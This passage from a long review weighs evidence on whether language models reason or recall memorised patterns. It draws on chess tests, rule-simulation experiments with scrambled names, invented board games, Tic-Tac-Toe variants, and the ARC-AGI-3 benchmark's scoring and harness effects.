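Pleiss and colleagues conclude that written reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. They base this on GPT-5's results at minimal and moderate effort, in standard notation. With moderate effort, its average loss was 11.72 in common positions, a fall of 77.24%, and 298.81 in random-placement positions, a fall of 64.69%. The starting values follow from these figures:

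common: 11.72 ÷ (1 − 0.7724) ≈ 51

random placement: 298.81 ÷ (1 − 0.6469) ≈ 846

The figures for random play in the table below follow in the same way from the reported averages over all three groups.

| Positions | Loss, minimal effort | Loss, moderate effort | Fall in centipawns | Fall in % | Tokens used at moderate effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 51 | 12 | 40 | 77 | 3,426 |
| Random play | 493 | 72 | 420 | 85 | 11,800 |
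| Random placement | 846 | 299 | 547 | 65 | 16,953 |

GPT-5 gained almost 14 times as many centipawns in random-placement positions as in common ones. It could not have gained nearly as much in common positions, where its loss was only 51 centipawns to begin with, so the researchers prefer to compare percentages. They point out that the loss in random-placement positions was 16 times the loss in common positions at minimal effort and 25 times at moderate effort. The ratio grew even though GPT-5 improved greatly in both groups.

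Even the percentages do not support their conclusion. The largest fall, 85%, was in random-play positions, none of which appear in the database. If reasoning mainly helped GPT-5 use what it had memorised, the largest fall should have been in common positions.

The researchers' other measure, the percentage fall in loss per 1,000 tokens, was 22.5% in common positions, 7.2% in random-play positions and 3.8% in random-placement positions. But a loss cannot fall by more than 100%, so this measure is biased against positions that take longer to work out. Even if GPT-5 had played perfectly in every random-placement position with the same number of tokens, it would have scored only 5.9%. Measured in centipawns, the gain per 1,000 tokens was about 12 in common positions and 32 in random-placement positions. Neither measure shows what an extra 1,000 tokens would have added, because the researchers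 tested only two settings.

The result for legal moves is also hard to explain as amplified memory. In random-placement positions, GPT-5's legal moves at minimal effort were no better than random and lost 537 centipawns on average, so there was little remembered skill to amplify. At moderate effort, its legal moves lost 186 centipawns on average, but it made far more of them, so the two averages cover different sets of positions. GPT-5 probably drew on its training, for example on how pieces move and how to look for a threat, but using such knowledge on a board unlike any in a recorded game is closer to applying a learned procedure than to recalling an answer.

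Even with reasoning, GPT-5 was not reliable. At moderate effort, it gave away about three pawns' worth of value per move in random-placement positions. In the example with the advanced pawn, it identified the check and found a legal reply, but that move, which the random-move baseline also happened to choose, lost the game.

### Difficulty, notation and human players

Random-placement positions may simply be harder. They often start with one side far ahead, and a single mistake can lose a queen. The researchers allow for this by comparing each model with the random-move baseline, but that baseline only measures how much an average move worsens the position, not how hard it is to find a good one. They suggest a better test that would match rare positions that can arise in play with common ones that have similar material and numbers of legal moves.

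The notation is another possible cause, because a model that misreads a FEN string may apply the rules correctly to the wrong board. The string for a common opening probably splits into familiar tokens, while the string for scattered pieces may not. The researchers varied the notation for the answer but not for the position.

A model's results can vary greatly between versions or test formats, as they do for GPT-3.5. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays at an estimated Elo rating of around 1700, about the level of a good club player, by writing the next move without any reasoning. The chat version that Pleiss and colleagues tested made illegal moves in 63% of even the most common positions. The two versions had different post-training, so the notation may not explain the gap.

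Nobody tested people on the 1,500 positions. Pleiss and colleagues argue that people would slow down on strange boards but still follow the rules. They cite an experiment in which experts and novices had to detect checks on boards that showed unfamiliar letters instead of the usual symbols. Both groups were slower but made errors less than 1% of the time. These players could see a board, though, so a fairer comparison with a model at minimal effort would be a person who reads a FEN string and has to answer at once.

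*Chess Puzzles* (December 2025), a test from the research group Epoch AI, compares models with people on 100 new positions that each have one best move. The games behind them began with six random moves by each side, so the positions partly resemble those in the random-play group. When the test was published, the best model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. Five experienced players each tried 20 of them and solved between 40% and 75%. The four who reported their times averaged between 2 and 7 minutes per puzzle. Judging by the models' scores, the puzzles the players tried were somewhat harder than the full set. The test has no group of common positions, so it cannot show how much familiarity helps.

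Cut-off answers were also a problem in this test. An audit in October 2026 found that several Claude configurations often ran out of tokens before submitting a move. Epoch AI now asks a model to continue when its answer is cut off.

### Leading models in whole games

Pleiss and colleagues tested no model at high effort and none released after February 2026. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had leading models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies play full games against each other. The models ran at their default settings, which may allow different amounts of reasoning. Each model received the position in FEN and all the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. After an invalid move, it could retry up to three times.

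Gemini 3 Pro, the highest-rated model in the tournament, needed fewer than one retry every five games. Pleiss and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash, from the same family, but not Gemini 3 Pro. Many positions in the middle of a game are new, so Gemini 3 Pro can evidently follow the rules in positions it has never seen. But these positions grew out of normal play, and the record of earlier moves gave it a second way to work out where the pieces were, so the result does not show how it would handle scattered pieces.

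Weaker models had far more trouble. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five retries per game, and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. Leaving the king in check was a frequent mistake, as it was in the random-placement positions. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think memorised openings partly explain why the early moves went well. But later positions are also more complicated, so whole games do not separate familiarity from difficulty any better than the three groups of positions do.

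In a second tournament, each game began from one of 20 openings to stop models from relying on the same few lines. The ranking hardly changed. But the 20 openings were the most popular on Lichess, so all of them had probably appeared many times in the models' training data.

### Language models trained on chess

Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, challenges some researchers' view that high scores on chess puzzles are a sign that language models trained on chess understand the game. The paper uses KinGPT, a network of only 25 million weights that learned from pairs of positions and best moves and can do nothing except choose a move. The main test used 300 puzzles in which the player can force checkmate within one to three moves, and none of the test positions appeared in KinGPT's puzzle training data.

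| Model | Weights | Best move found, % of positions | Legal moves, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, trained on puzzles | 25 million | 81.7 | 98.5 |
| KinGPT, trained on computer games | 25 million | 2.2 | 28.3 |
| KinGPT, trained on both | 25 million | 84.6 | 99.5 |
| ChessGPT-Base, trained on games, puzzles and chess websites | 3 billion | 27.9 | 83.7 |

On a wider range of puzzles, KinGPT also outscored C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning (70.3% against 53.6%), although the two models were tested on different samples. Tang concludes that pattern matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained models.

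The comparison shows that a model can score well on such puzzles without a broad understanding of chess, but it does not show how KinGPT finds its moves. The test positions were new, so KinGPT was not recalling stored answers. It may have substituted familiar fragments or learned a narrow procedure for spotting checkmates, and a small network could do either. Random-placement positions might help distinguish these explanations, but Tang did not use any.

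Tang also takes the gap between the first two KinGPT models as evidence that the kind of position a model trains on largely determines whether it makes legal moves. However, the puzzle version trained on 13.3 million positions and the game version on about 55,000, and the puzzle version also trained for 20 times as long. The gap could come from the amount of training instead.

Small changes to the prompt provide stronger evidence of brittleness. ChessGPT's developers reported that its accuracy rose from 26.5% to 71.4% when the prompt included the number of moves to checkmate. They took such results as a sign that the model understood the rules. When Tang repeated the comparison on the new puzzles, accuracy rose only from 27.9% to 30.5%, which could be due to chance. The same hint raised the share of legal moves from 5.5% to 20.0% for one general language model and cut it from 19.3% to 3.1%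 for another of similar size. A model working out legal moves from the board should not react so strongly to a hint about checkmate.

A language model's chess strength may also come from another program inside it. In October 2026, Princeton researchers released Queen, a language model with 4 billion weights that explains its moves and plays at an Elo rating of 2697, well into grandmaster range. It contains a network from Leela Chess Zero that processes the board position. Without that network, Queen's rating fell to 514 and it lost all 32 of its games, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026). Queen had learned to depend on the network, so the lower rating does not measure how well a language model could learn to play alone.

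### Following the rules on impossible boards

A network can learn chess rules that hold far outside its training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's best move, using about half a billion positions from online games. The network has the same basic design as a language model but reads only chess positions and writes no reasoning. Because they controlled its training data, they could remove every position in which one side has more pieces of a kind than it starts with, such as three white queens, or has two bishops on squares of the same colour.

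The network's moves were always legal on familiar kinds of position, and at least 97% were legal on the kinds the researchers had removed. On an extreme set of boards with up to 15 white knights and four white rooks, 90.2% of its moves were legal. Black had only a king on these boards, so White could never be in check, and the boards did not test the rule that caused most of GPT-5's trouble.

The network also made legal moves 96% of the time when the pieces behind the pawns started in a random order, but this is weaker evidence. Pawns can always advance from their starting squares, so a network that only moved pawns would have scored 100%.

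The network was much worse at choosing good moves. It matched Stockfish's first choice in 56% of ordinary test positions, but in only 2% of positions with many knights and rooks. Mészáros and colleagues also entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess and fifth when the starting order of the pieces was random. In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, it came last against versions of a similar program, though about 96% of its moves were still legal.

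Networks that answer without written reasoning can therefore avoid the failures that GPT-5, Gemini and Opus show at low effort. The small network was trained on hundreds of millions of positions labeled with the best move, while general language models learn chess from whatever their training text contains.

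## New games with the rules stated

In the chess tests, models had to remember the rules from their training. When experimenters invent a game and state its rules in the prompt, not knowing the rules cannot explain a failure. The model also cannot have memorized moves from earlier matches, because nobody has played the game before. A model that plays correctly must have applied the stated rules, unless the new game is so similar to an existing one that familiar moves work.

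Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that understands every rule can still lose track of the pieces or miss a good move.

### Rules written as logic

Researchers in General Game Playing build programs that receive the rules of a game only just before playing it. The rules are written in the Game Description Language (GDL), which describes a game as a list of facts and logical rules. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) used GDL to test whether language models can work out what a set of rules implies. They also replaced the names in the rules with meaningless ones.

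The table shows a small game in both forms. A rook stands on the first of three squares and may move only to the next square.

| Meaning | Meaningful names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| White is a player | `(role white)` | `(role term1)` |
| The rook starts on a | `(init (at rook a))` | `(init (term2 term3 term4))` |
| b comes after a | `(link a b)` | `(term5 term4 term6)` |
| c comes after b | `(link b c)` | `(term5 term6 term7)` |
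| White may move the rook to the next square | `(<= (legal white (move rook ?x ?y)) (true (at rook ?x)) (link ?x ?y))` | `(<= (legal term1 (term8 term3 ?term9 ?term10)) (true (term2 term3 ?term9)) (term5 ?term9 ?term10))` |
| After a move, the rook is on its new square | `(<= (next (at rook ?y)) (does white (move rook ?x ?y)))` | `(<= (next (term2 term3 ?term10)) (does term1 (term8 term3 ?term9 ?term10)))` |

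A question mark marks a variable, and `<=` means that the first part is true if everything after it is true. White has one legal move at the start, from `a` to `b`. A model that relies on the word "rook" might add a move directly from `a` to `c`, because a chess rook can slide any distance along an empty row. The scrambled rules describe the same game without any word that suggests this extra move.

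In GDL, anything the rules do not derive is false. After White's move, the last rule puts the rook on b, and no rule keeps it on a. The complete new state is therefore the single fact `(at rook b)`, or `(term2 term3 term6)` in the scrambled version.

Świechowski and colleagues used 35 games from public collections, including chess, checkers and Connect Four. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They told the models to give only the answer. Unlike the other three, Llama has no separate reasoning stage, so it had to answer immediately.

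A conventional program computed the correct answers. One score, the Jaccard index, gives partial credit by dividing the number of facts the model's answer shares with the correct answer by the number that appear in either. If the correct state has ten facts and the model gives nine of them plus a false one, it scores 9/11, or about 0.82. The stricter score, shown below, is the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

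| Task | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the state after one move | 96 | 84 | 81 | 31 |
| List every legal move | 84 | 69 | 71 | 14 |
| Give the state after five moves from the start | 73 | 59 | 39 | 13 |
| Choose five legal moves and give the final state | 65 | 47 | 35 | 10 |

Familiar games could still be hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed exactly the right moves in all the positions from a three-player version of Pac-Man, but in only 15% of the chess positions. Chess has many moves with special conditions, and a list that omits even one move is wrong. Across the 35 games, the model did worse when rules depended on long chains of other rules.

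Models made some errors by assuming sensible rules that were not stated. In a trading game called *farmers*, players would expect that buying one kind of good replaces the goods they already hold, but the description omits this rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission when asked whether the description had mistakes, but behaved as if the rule existed when it had to simulate the game.

Small versions of checkers have a similar trap. The starting state describes both black and white squares, but the rules carry only the black ones forward, so the white squares should disappear after the first move, and models often kept them. This probably explains why Gemini 2.5 Pro never gave an exact answer for one move from the start of one such game, although it was always right when the prompt supplied a later position. A person might well make the same "correction", as with the altered puzzles that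 look like misquotations.

### What the names contribute

To test the effect of names, Świechowski and colleagues repeated the five-move task with three kinds of replacement: numbered terms, as in the table above; unrelated nouns, so that "cell" became "openvessel"; and random strings such as "AoinIj6". The figures are again percentages of exact answers.

| Names in the rules | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
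|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73 | 59 | 39 | 13 |
| Random strings | 64 | 41 | 8 | 6 |
| Numbered terms | 58 | 43 | 8 | 1 |
| Unrelated nouns | 52 | 31 | 1 | 0 |

When random strings replaced words like "rook", Gemini 2.5 Pro still gave an exact answer more than half the time, so it did not need those words to follow the rules. Its drop in exact answers was not statistically significant, and its average partial score rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.90. GPT-OSS lost most of its accuracy.

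Good names help a solver keep track, so the drops do not measure only reliance on training data. A programmer would also make more mistakes in code where every variable had a name like "term12". The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with original names and with numbered terms grew from 9 points after one move to 18 after ten, which suggests the model had trouble keeping track. Nobody gave the scrambled rules to people, so the size of this effect is unknown.

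The results with unrelated nouns are better evidence that the meaning of the names affects the models. These nouns were significantly harder than random strings for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS. If the models had treated the names only as labels, ordinary words should have been no harder than strings of letters and digits. The researchers suggest that the everyday meanings of the nouns interfered with the rules.

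Renaming also leaves the structure of a game intact. A model could in principle recognise chess from the number of piece types and how they move, then use what it knows about chess. A test can rule this out only by using a game invented for the test.

### Games that a language model invented

In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 invent 1,000 two-player games, writing a rulebook for each and a program to run it. They discarded games that crashed, never ended or needed too much computing power, and called the resulting test gg-bench.

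The researchers trained an opponent for each game by reinforcement learning, mostly against earlier versions of itself. Before each move, the agent simulated 100 games from the current position. They kept a game only if one version of its agent beat another more than 80% of the time, and they used the weaker version as the opponent. This left 126 games, each with an opponent that a better player could beat.

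Each language model played every game 30 times. The prompt contained the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves.

| Model | Average win rate, % |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o | 8.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 32.5 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 36.3 |

Because the prompt listed the legal moves, the win rates mainly measure strategy. In one game that o1 lost, both sides moved pieces along a track and tried to reach the other's territory. o1 traded pieces, did not defend its own end and left one piece in its starting position for the whole game.

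A low win rate is weak evidence of pattern matching because the opponents had practised each game for up to a million steps, while the language models were reading the rules for the first time. No people played for comparison. The difference between the two groups of models is more informative. The reasoning models won more than three times as often under the same rules and against the same opponents, so written reasoning seems to help even when there are no stored games to recall. However, the groups also differ in other aspects of their training.

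Inventing the games may have helped o1, but its lead over the other two reasoning models was within the margin of error.

### Judging a game before playing it

To compare models with people, researchers need games that are quick to explain. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created 121 games based on Tic-Tac-Toe by changing the board size, the number of pieces in a row needed to win, or rules such as which directions count. In some games, a player who completes a row loses.

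About 20 people judged each game from its rules and an empty board. They estimated how likely a draw was and how often the first player would win if there was no draw. From these estimates, the researchers calculated the first player's expected payoff, which is the first player's chance of winning minus the second player's. Suppose someone expects draws 80% of the time and thinks the first player wins 60% of the remaining games. The first player would then win 12% of all games and the second 8%, so the payoff would be 0.04 and the game nearly fair.

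People seemed to reach their judgments by imagining a few rounds of rather shallow play. A program that looked only one move ahead and simulated about six games accounted for 81% of the variation in their average judgments, compared with 65% for one that searched about five moves ahead.

In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) then asked language models the same questions. For 78 of the games, they could estimate the result of perfect play mathematically or by extensive computer search. The table shows the proportion of the variation in those results that each set of judgments accounted for, from 0 to 1.

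| Source of the judgments | Agreement with perfect play (R²) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, answer only | 0.31 |
| GPT-4, with written steps | 0.38 |
| Simulated games with random moves | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.43 |
| o1 | 0.50 |
| People who had not played the games | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 |
| o3 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 |

GPT-4 did no better than a program that simulated random moves. Three of the reasoning models beat the people, although the people were novices. GPT-5 was more accurate than o3 but agreed less with people's judgments, because people made mistakes that it did not.

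Additional reasoning reversed GPT-5's evaluation of one game, played on a 5 × 5 board where three in a row wins but the first player can win only on a diagonal. This restriction looks like a handicap. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 put the first player's payoff at −0.63 on average, which strongly favours the second player. People put it at 0.12. At high effort, GPT-5 answered 1.00, a certain win for the first player.

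The high-effort answer is correct. The first player takes the centre, which lies on two long diagonals, and the second player can block only one of them. The first player then places a piece next to the centre on the other diagonal, and can now complete a row of three at either end. The second player can block only one end and has too few pieces to win first. A player can find this win without having seen the variant before, but it takes a few steps of imagined play, and judging the game by its apparent handicap gives the wrong answer.

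Models often judged a game by comparing it with others. The researchers used o3 to classify the written reasoning of three models on the payoff question. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned other games in 77% of its answers and played out moves in 15%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 83% and 44%. The comparisons were not always reliable. DeepSeek-R1 stated in one answer that five in a row on a 15 × 15 board is a win for the first player, and in another that it is a draw with perfect play.

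When a model compares a new game with old ones, a correct judgment may come partly from remembered facts about similar games. The comparison doesn't necessarily replace reasoning, since a person would also think of Tic-Tac-Toe.

The researchers also asked how much fun each game would be. Reasoning models generally came closer to people's ratings than models that answered directly, but more advanced reasoning models were not consistently closer. These ratings are weak evidence about problem-solving, because people disagreed more about fun than about fairness and there is no correct answer to compare with.

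### Turning the rules into a player

Current models can also write a program that plays the game for them. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) tested this in November 2026 on 20 unpublished games. The games resemble those in ARC-AGI-3, where players must discover the rules, but here the models received each game's source code. The prompt left out any code that solved the game and about half of the levels, including the last level of every game.

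The models had to write a program to play the games instead of playing them directly. The program saw only the current screen, a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, and chose actions. Lehmann then ran it on the missing levels, often with new colours, new shapes or a rotated board. It had to finish a level within about three times the length of the shortest solution.

In one version of the task, the player was an ordinary Python program. In two others, it was a neural network whose weights the model had to write without training it. One of these fixed the network's design, and the other let the model choose it. The table gives the percentage of attempts at unseen levels that succeeded. In every column but the first, models could revise their player up to three times after seeing how it failed on the known levels.

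| Model | Python, first attempt | Python, revised | Network of its own design | Network of fixed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 95 | 100 | 90 | 56 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96 | 100 | 84 | 43 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 97 | 98 | 74 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85 | 97 | 68 | 36 |

These programs solved almost every level that the models had never seen, so they were not tuned to the levels in the prompt. They succeeded equally often on easy and hard games. Programs by two smaller models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, solved only about 45% of the unseen levels on their first attempts.

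The networks the models designed were programs in another form. About 93% of their weights were exactly zero, and most of the others were simple numbers such as 1 or −1, which the models arranged to carry out logical steps. Whenever a model's first network solved at least half of the unseen levels in a game, its first Python program for that game also did. Understanding a game well enough to program it therefore seems necessary for designing a good network.

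Lehmann also trained the fixed network the usual way, by having it imitate correct solutions to the known levels. It then solved 95% of those levels from their starting positions but succeeded in only 11% of attempts at new levels. Even on known levels, its success rate fell from 92% to 13% when the graphics changed. The trained network had learned solutions that hardly transferred, whereas the written players used the rules. The comparison is unequal because the trained network never had access to the source code, but it shows that a network may learn little about a game from a small set of solved examples.

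### Does writing a solver count as solving?

A program can do much of a player's work by copying the rules from the source code, simulating thousands of moves and keeping the sequence that reaches the goal. Search methods like this are standard in algorithms textbooks, and the models have certainly seen them.

To measure how much simulation and search contribute, Lehmann asked the four models for programs that could do neither. The models' first attempts solved 40% of the unseen levels, compared with 85% to 97% without this restriction. The restricted programs also had to choose each action within 50 milliseconds, which may explain some of the gap, but much of the unrestricted programs' success evidently came from search.

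Writing the program still required work the models could not have copied. Each program had to recognise the objects on the screen, even after their colours and shapes changed, and reconstruct the state of the game. It also had to handle levels the model could not inspect. This differs from the Tower of Hanoi program in Lawsen's test, which a model could have recalled whole from its training data.

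Writing a program that solves new levels of an unpublished game counts as problem-solving, since the program works beyond the cases seen in training. This is arguably a higher standard than playing one level well. But a model that writes a good search program may not be able to search well itself. Lehmann did not ask the models to play move by move, so the study cannot show how well they would play without a program.

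### How new is a new game?

Every game in these studies has some familiar elements. The 121 board games all involve placing pieces on a grid, and Collins and colleagues point out that they are new only within a familiar kind of game. Lehmann's private games use familiar ideas such as finding a path or matching colours, and a language model helped to write them.

A language model may also write a game that already exists. In *Isolation*, one of the games that o1 wrote for gg-bench, two players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13. Nobody may claim a square next to one already taken, and the player who makes the last move wins. Mathematicians know this game as Dawson's Chess, after a puzzle from the 1930s. On a line of 13, the first player can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring each of the opponent's moves. A model could work out this strategy or reproduce it from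 its training data.

The problem was worse when Verma and colleagues had GPT-4o invent the games. Only 10 of its 1,000 games passed the filters, and 8 of those were nearly identical to Tic-Tac-Toe. The researchers checked o1's games with software that detects plagiarised code. The median similarity between a game and its closest match in the set was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.72 for known cases of plagiarism. This shows that the games differ from each other, but Verma and colleagues leave to later work whether they also differ from games in o1's training data.

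Collins and colleagues measured each game's distance from Tic-Tac-Toe by counting the traits that differed. For example, a game on a larger board that requires four in a row and counts only diagonals differs in three traits. They found no clear link between this count and how much reasoning language models wrote. But counting gives every change equal weight. Letting the first player place two pieces at the start of Tic-Tac-Toe changes only one trait, yet it turns a game that good players always draw into a certain win for that player.

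Researchers could also compare a new game's code or formal rules with a large library of known games, after renaming everything consistently. This would catch copies that differ only in their names, but not equivalent games whose rules are written differently. For example, suppose two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, the game becomes Tic-Tac-Toe, but the code for the two games could look completely different.

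For models with published training data, such as Olmo, researchers could search the data for rules similar in meaning to those of a new game, as Spiesberger and colleagues did for programming problems. They could then check whether a model plays better when the closest match is more similar to the game's rules. As with other frequency studies, they would need to compare games of equal difficulty.

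A more direct measure would be how well an old strategy works unchanged in the new game. Lehmann did something similar for new levels by replaying the solution to the known level that looked most like each one. This worked in only 2.5% of attempts, so the new levels required new solutions. The same test could apply to whole games. A version of Tic-Tac-Toe in which three in a row loses differs from the original in only one rule, but a player who kept trying to complete rows would do very badly.

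## New games with the rules hidden: ARC-AGI-3

In the games described so far, players received the rules or the source code and had to apply them, but ARC-AGI-3 gives them neither. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released the games on 25 March 2026. Human designers made each game by hand, and players start with "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals", according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there.

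Each game takes place on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player can press one of five keys, click on a cell or undo the last action. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The first level is easy and introduces the controls. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

The Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the designers tried to limit the use of prior knowledge. The games rely only on basic ideas such as persistent objects, symmetry, gravity and characters that pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also checked whether a single program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar.

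The Foundation published 25 games and keeps 110 hidden. It uses half of the hidden games to test commercial models and the other half for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that "Humans score 100%" therefore means some people could solve each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

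### Counting actions

The score compares how many actions a model and a person need to finish a level they have never seen. The human baseline, h, is the median number of actions among the people who finished the level (the higher of the two middle values if there are two). If the model needs a actions, its score for the level is:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

Because the ratio h ÷ a is squared, a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Reasoning between actions does not count as an action. The ratio is capped at 1.15 so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate the result.

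The score for a game is an average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Here is an invented example with five levels:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

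The weights add up to 15, so the model scores 7.03 ÷ 15, or about 47%. A game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the model finished, which is 10 ÷ 15 here. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

The *ARC-AGI-3* report gives 115% as the highest possible level score, but its formula squares the capped ratio, which makes the maximum 132%. Either way, a model can score 100% on a game even if it was slower than people on some levels, as long as it finished every level and was faster on others.

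To limit costs, the Foundation stops a model on any level once it has used five times the median number of human actions. A model that would have finished the level with more actions therefore scores zero on it, as does a model that didn't know how to play.

### From below 1% to 99.9%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among leading models, at 0.5%. In a five-level game, a model that matches people on the first level and completes no others scores 1/15, or 6.7%. A model that did this in 4 of 55 games and completed no levels in the rest would score about 0.5% overall.

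A player can score higher than that with hardly any understanding. In a preview competition in the summer of 2025, a small image-processing network learned which actions would change the screen and explored as much as it could to look for a winning sequence. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

Language models improved quickly after July 2026, but their scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that feeds a model observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. The Foundation uses the same standard harness for every model. Its Provider Adapter also preserves a model's reasoning between actions. The Foundation released its latest results on 4 December. The December figures below come from a news report in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

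| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness, % | Provider Adapter, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

Competition entries have to run offline, which rules out the leading commercial models. Tufa Labs, a research group, won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. It had earlier won a prize for the best entry up to the end of June, using a small open model that ARC Prize says played by writing and running Python code. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize.

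### What the harness changes

The standard harness shows a model a record of its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the private reasoning behind them. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness deletes the oldest part. Each screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds at most 42 screens.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the low scores partly measured lost memory, because GPT-5.6 Sol had to interpret the game afresh before every action, without the plans and insights behind its earlier moves. OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings that it uses in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises the older parts of a long conversation instead of deleting them. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the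 model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates from the Foundation's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

The Provider Adapter works in the same way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, compares the two harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
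| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More effort helped a great deal with the standard harness and hardly at all with the adapter. This fits OpenAI's explanation, because a model that has to work the game out again at every step benefits from more reasoning per step. But the adapter scores are so close to 100% that more effort could hardly raise them.

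Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra still scored 96.7% using the adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". That setting should leave little private reasoning for the adapter to preserve. Compaction may account for much of the improvement, or Astra may have reasoned in its visible replies, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the chess test when its separate reasoning was off.

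Constantin points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. But the article's title gives the harness too much credit. With the standard harness and maximum effort, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol, and changing Astra's harness added another 37. Sol reached only 38.3% with preserved reasoning, even on the easier public games, so the harness alone doesn't explain Astra's result.

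### Does a low score show that a model cannot reason?

A person who forgot every thought after each move would also do badly at these games, however well they reasoned about each screen. A low score with the standard harness is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot reason.

However, the Foundation told the models in its launch prompt that their whole reply would be carried over to the next turn, so they could have written down what they had learned. Early models may have failed partly because they took poor notes, which is a real weakness but a different one from being unable to discover a rule. OpenAI trains its models to think in private messages that remain available later, so they had little need to learn to copy conclusions into their replies.

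Lost memory also makes individual mistakes hard to interpret. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one common failure, a model understood a particular effect but misunderstood the game as a whole. The replays also show where a model abandoned a correct hypothesis. The model may have misjudged the evidence, or the harness may have deleted the reasoning behind the hypothesis.

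A fairer test for missing ability is to restore the model's memory and see which failures remain. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that lets a model search its earlier observations with Python code. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, TR87, but stayed at 0% on another, BP35. The researchers had seen neither game when they built the harness. Opus 4.6 evidently already had the ability to solve TR87. Its failure on BP35 is better evidence of a real limit, although a different harness might have helped there too.

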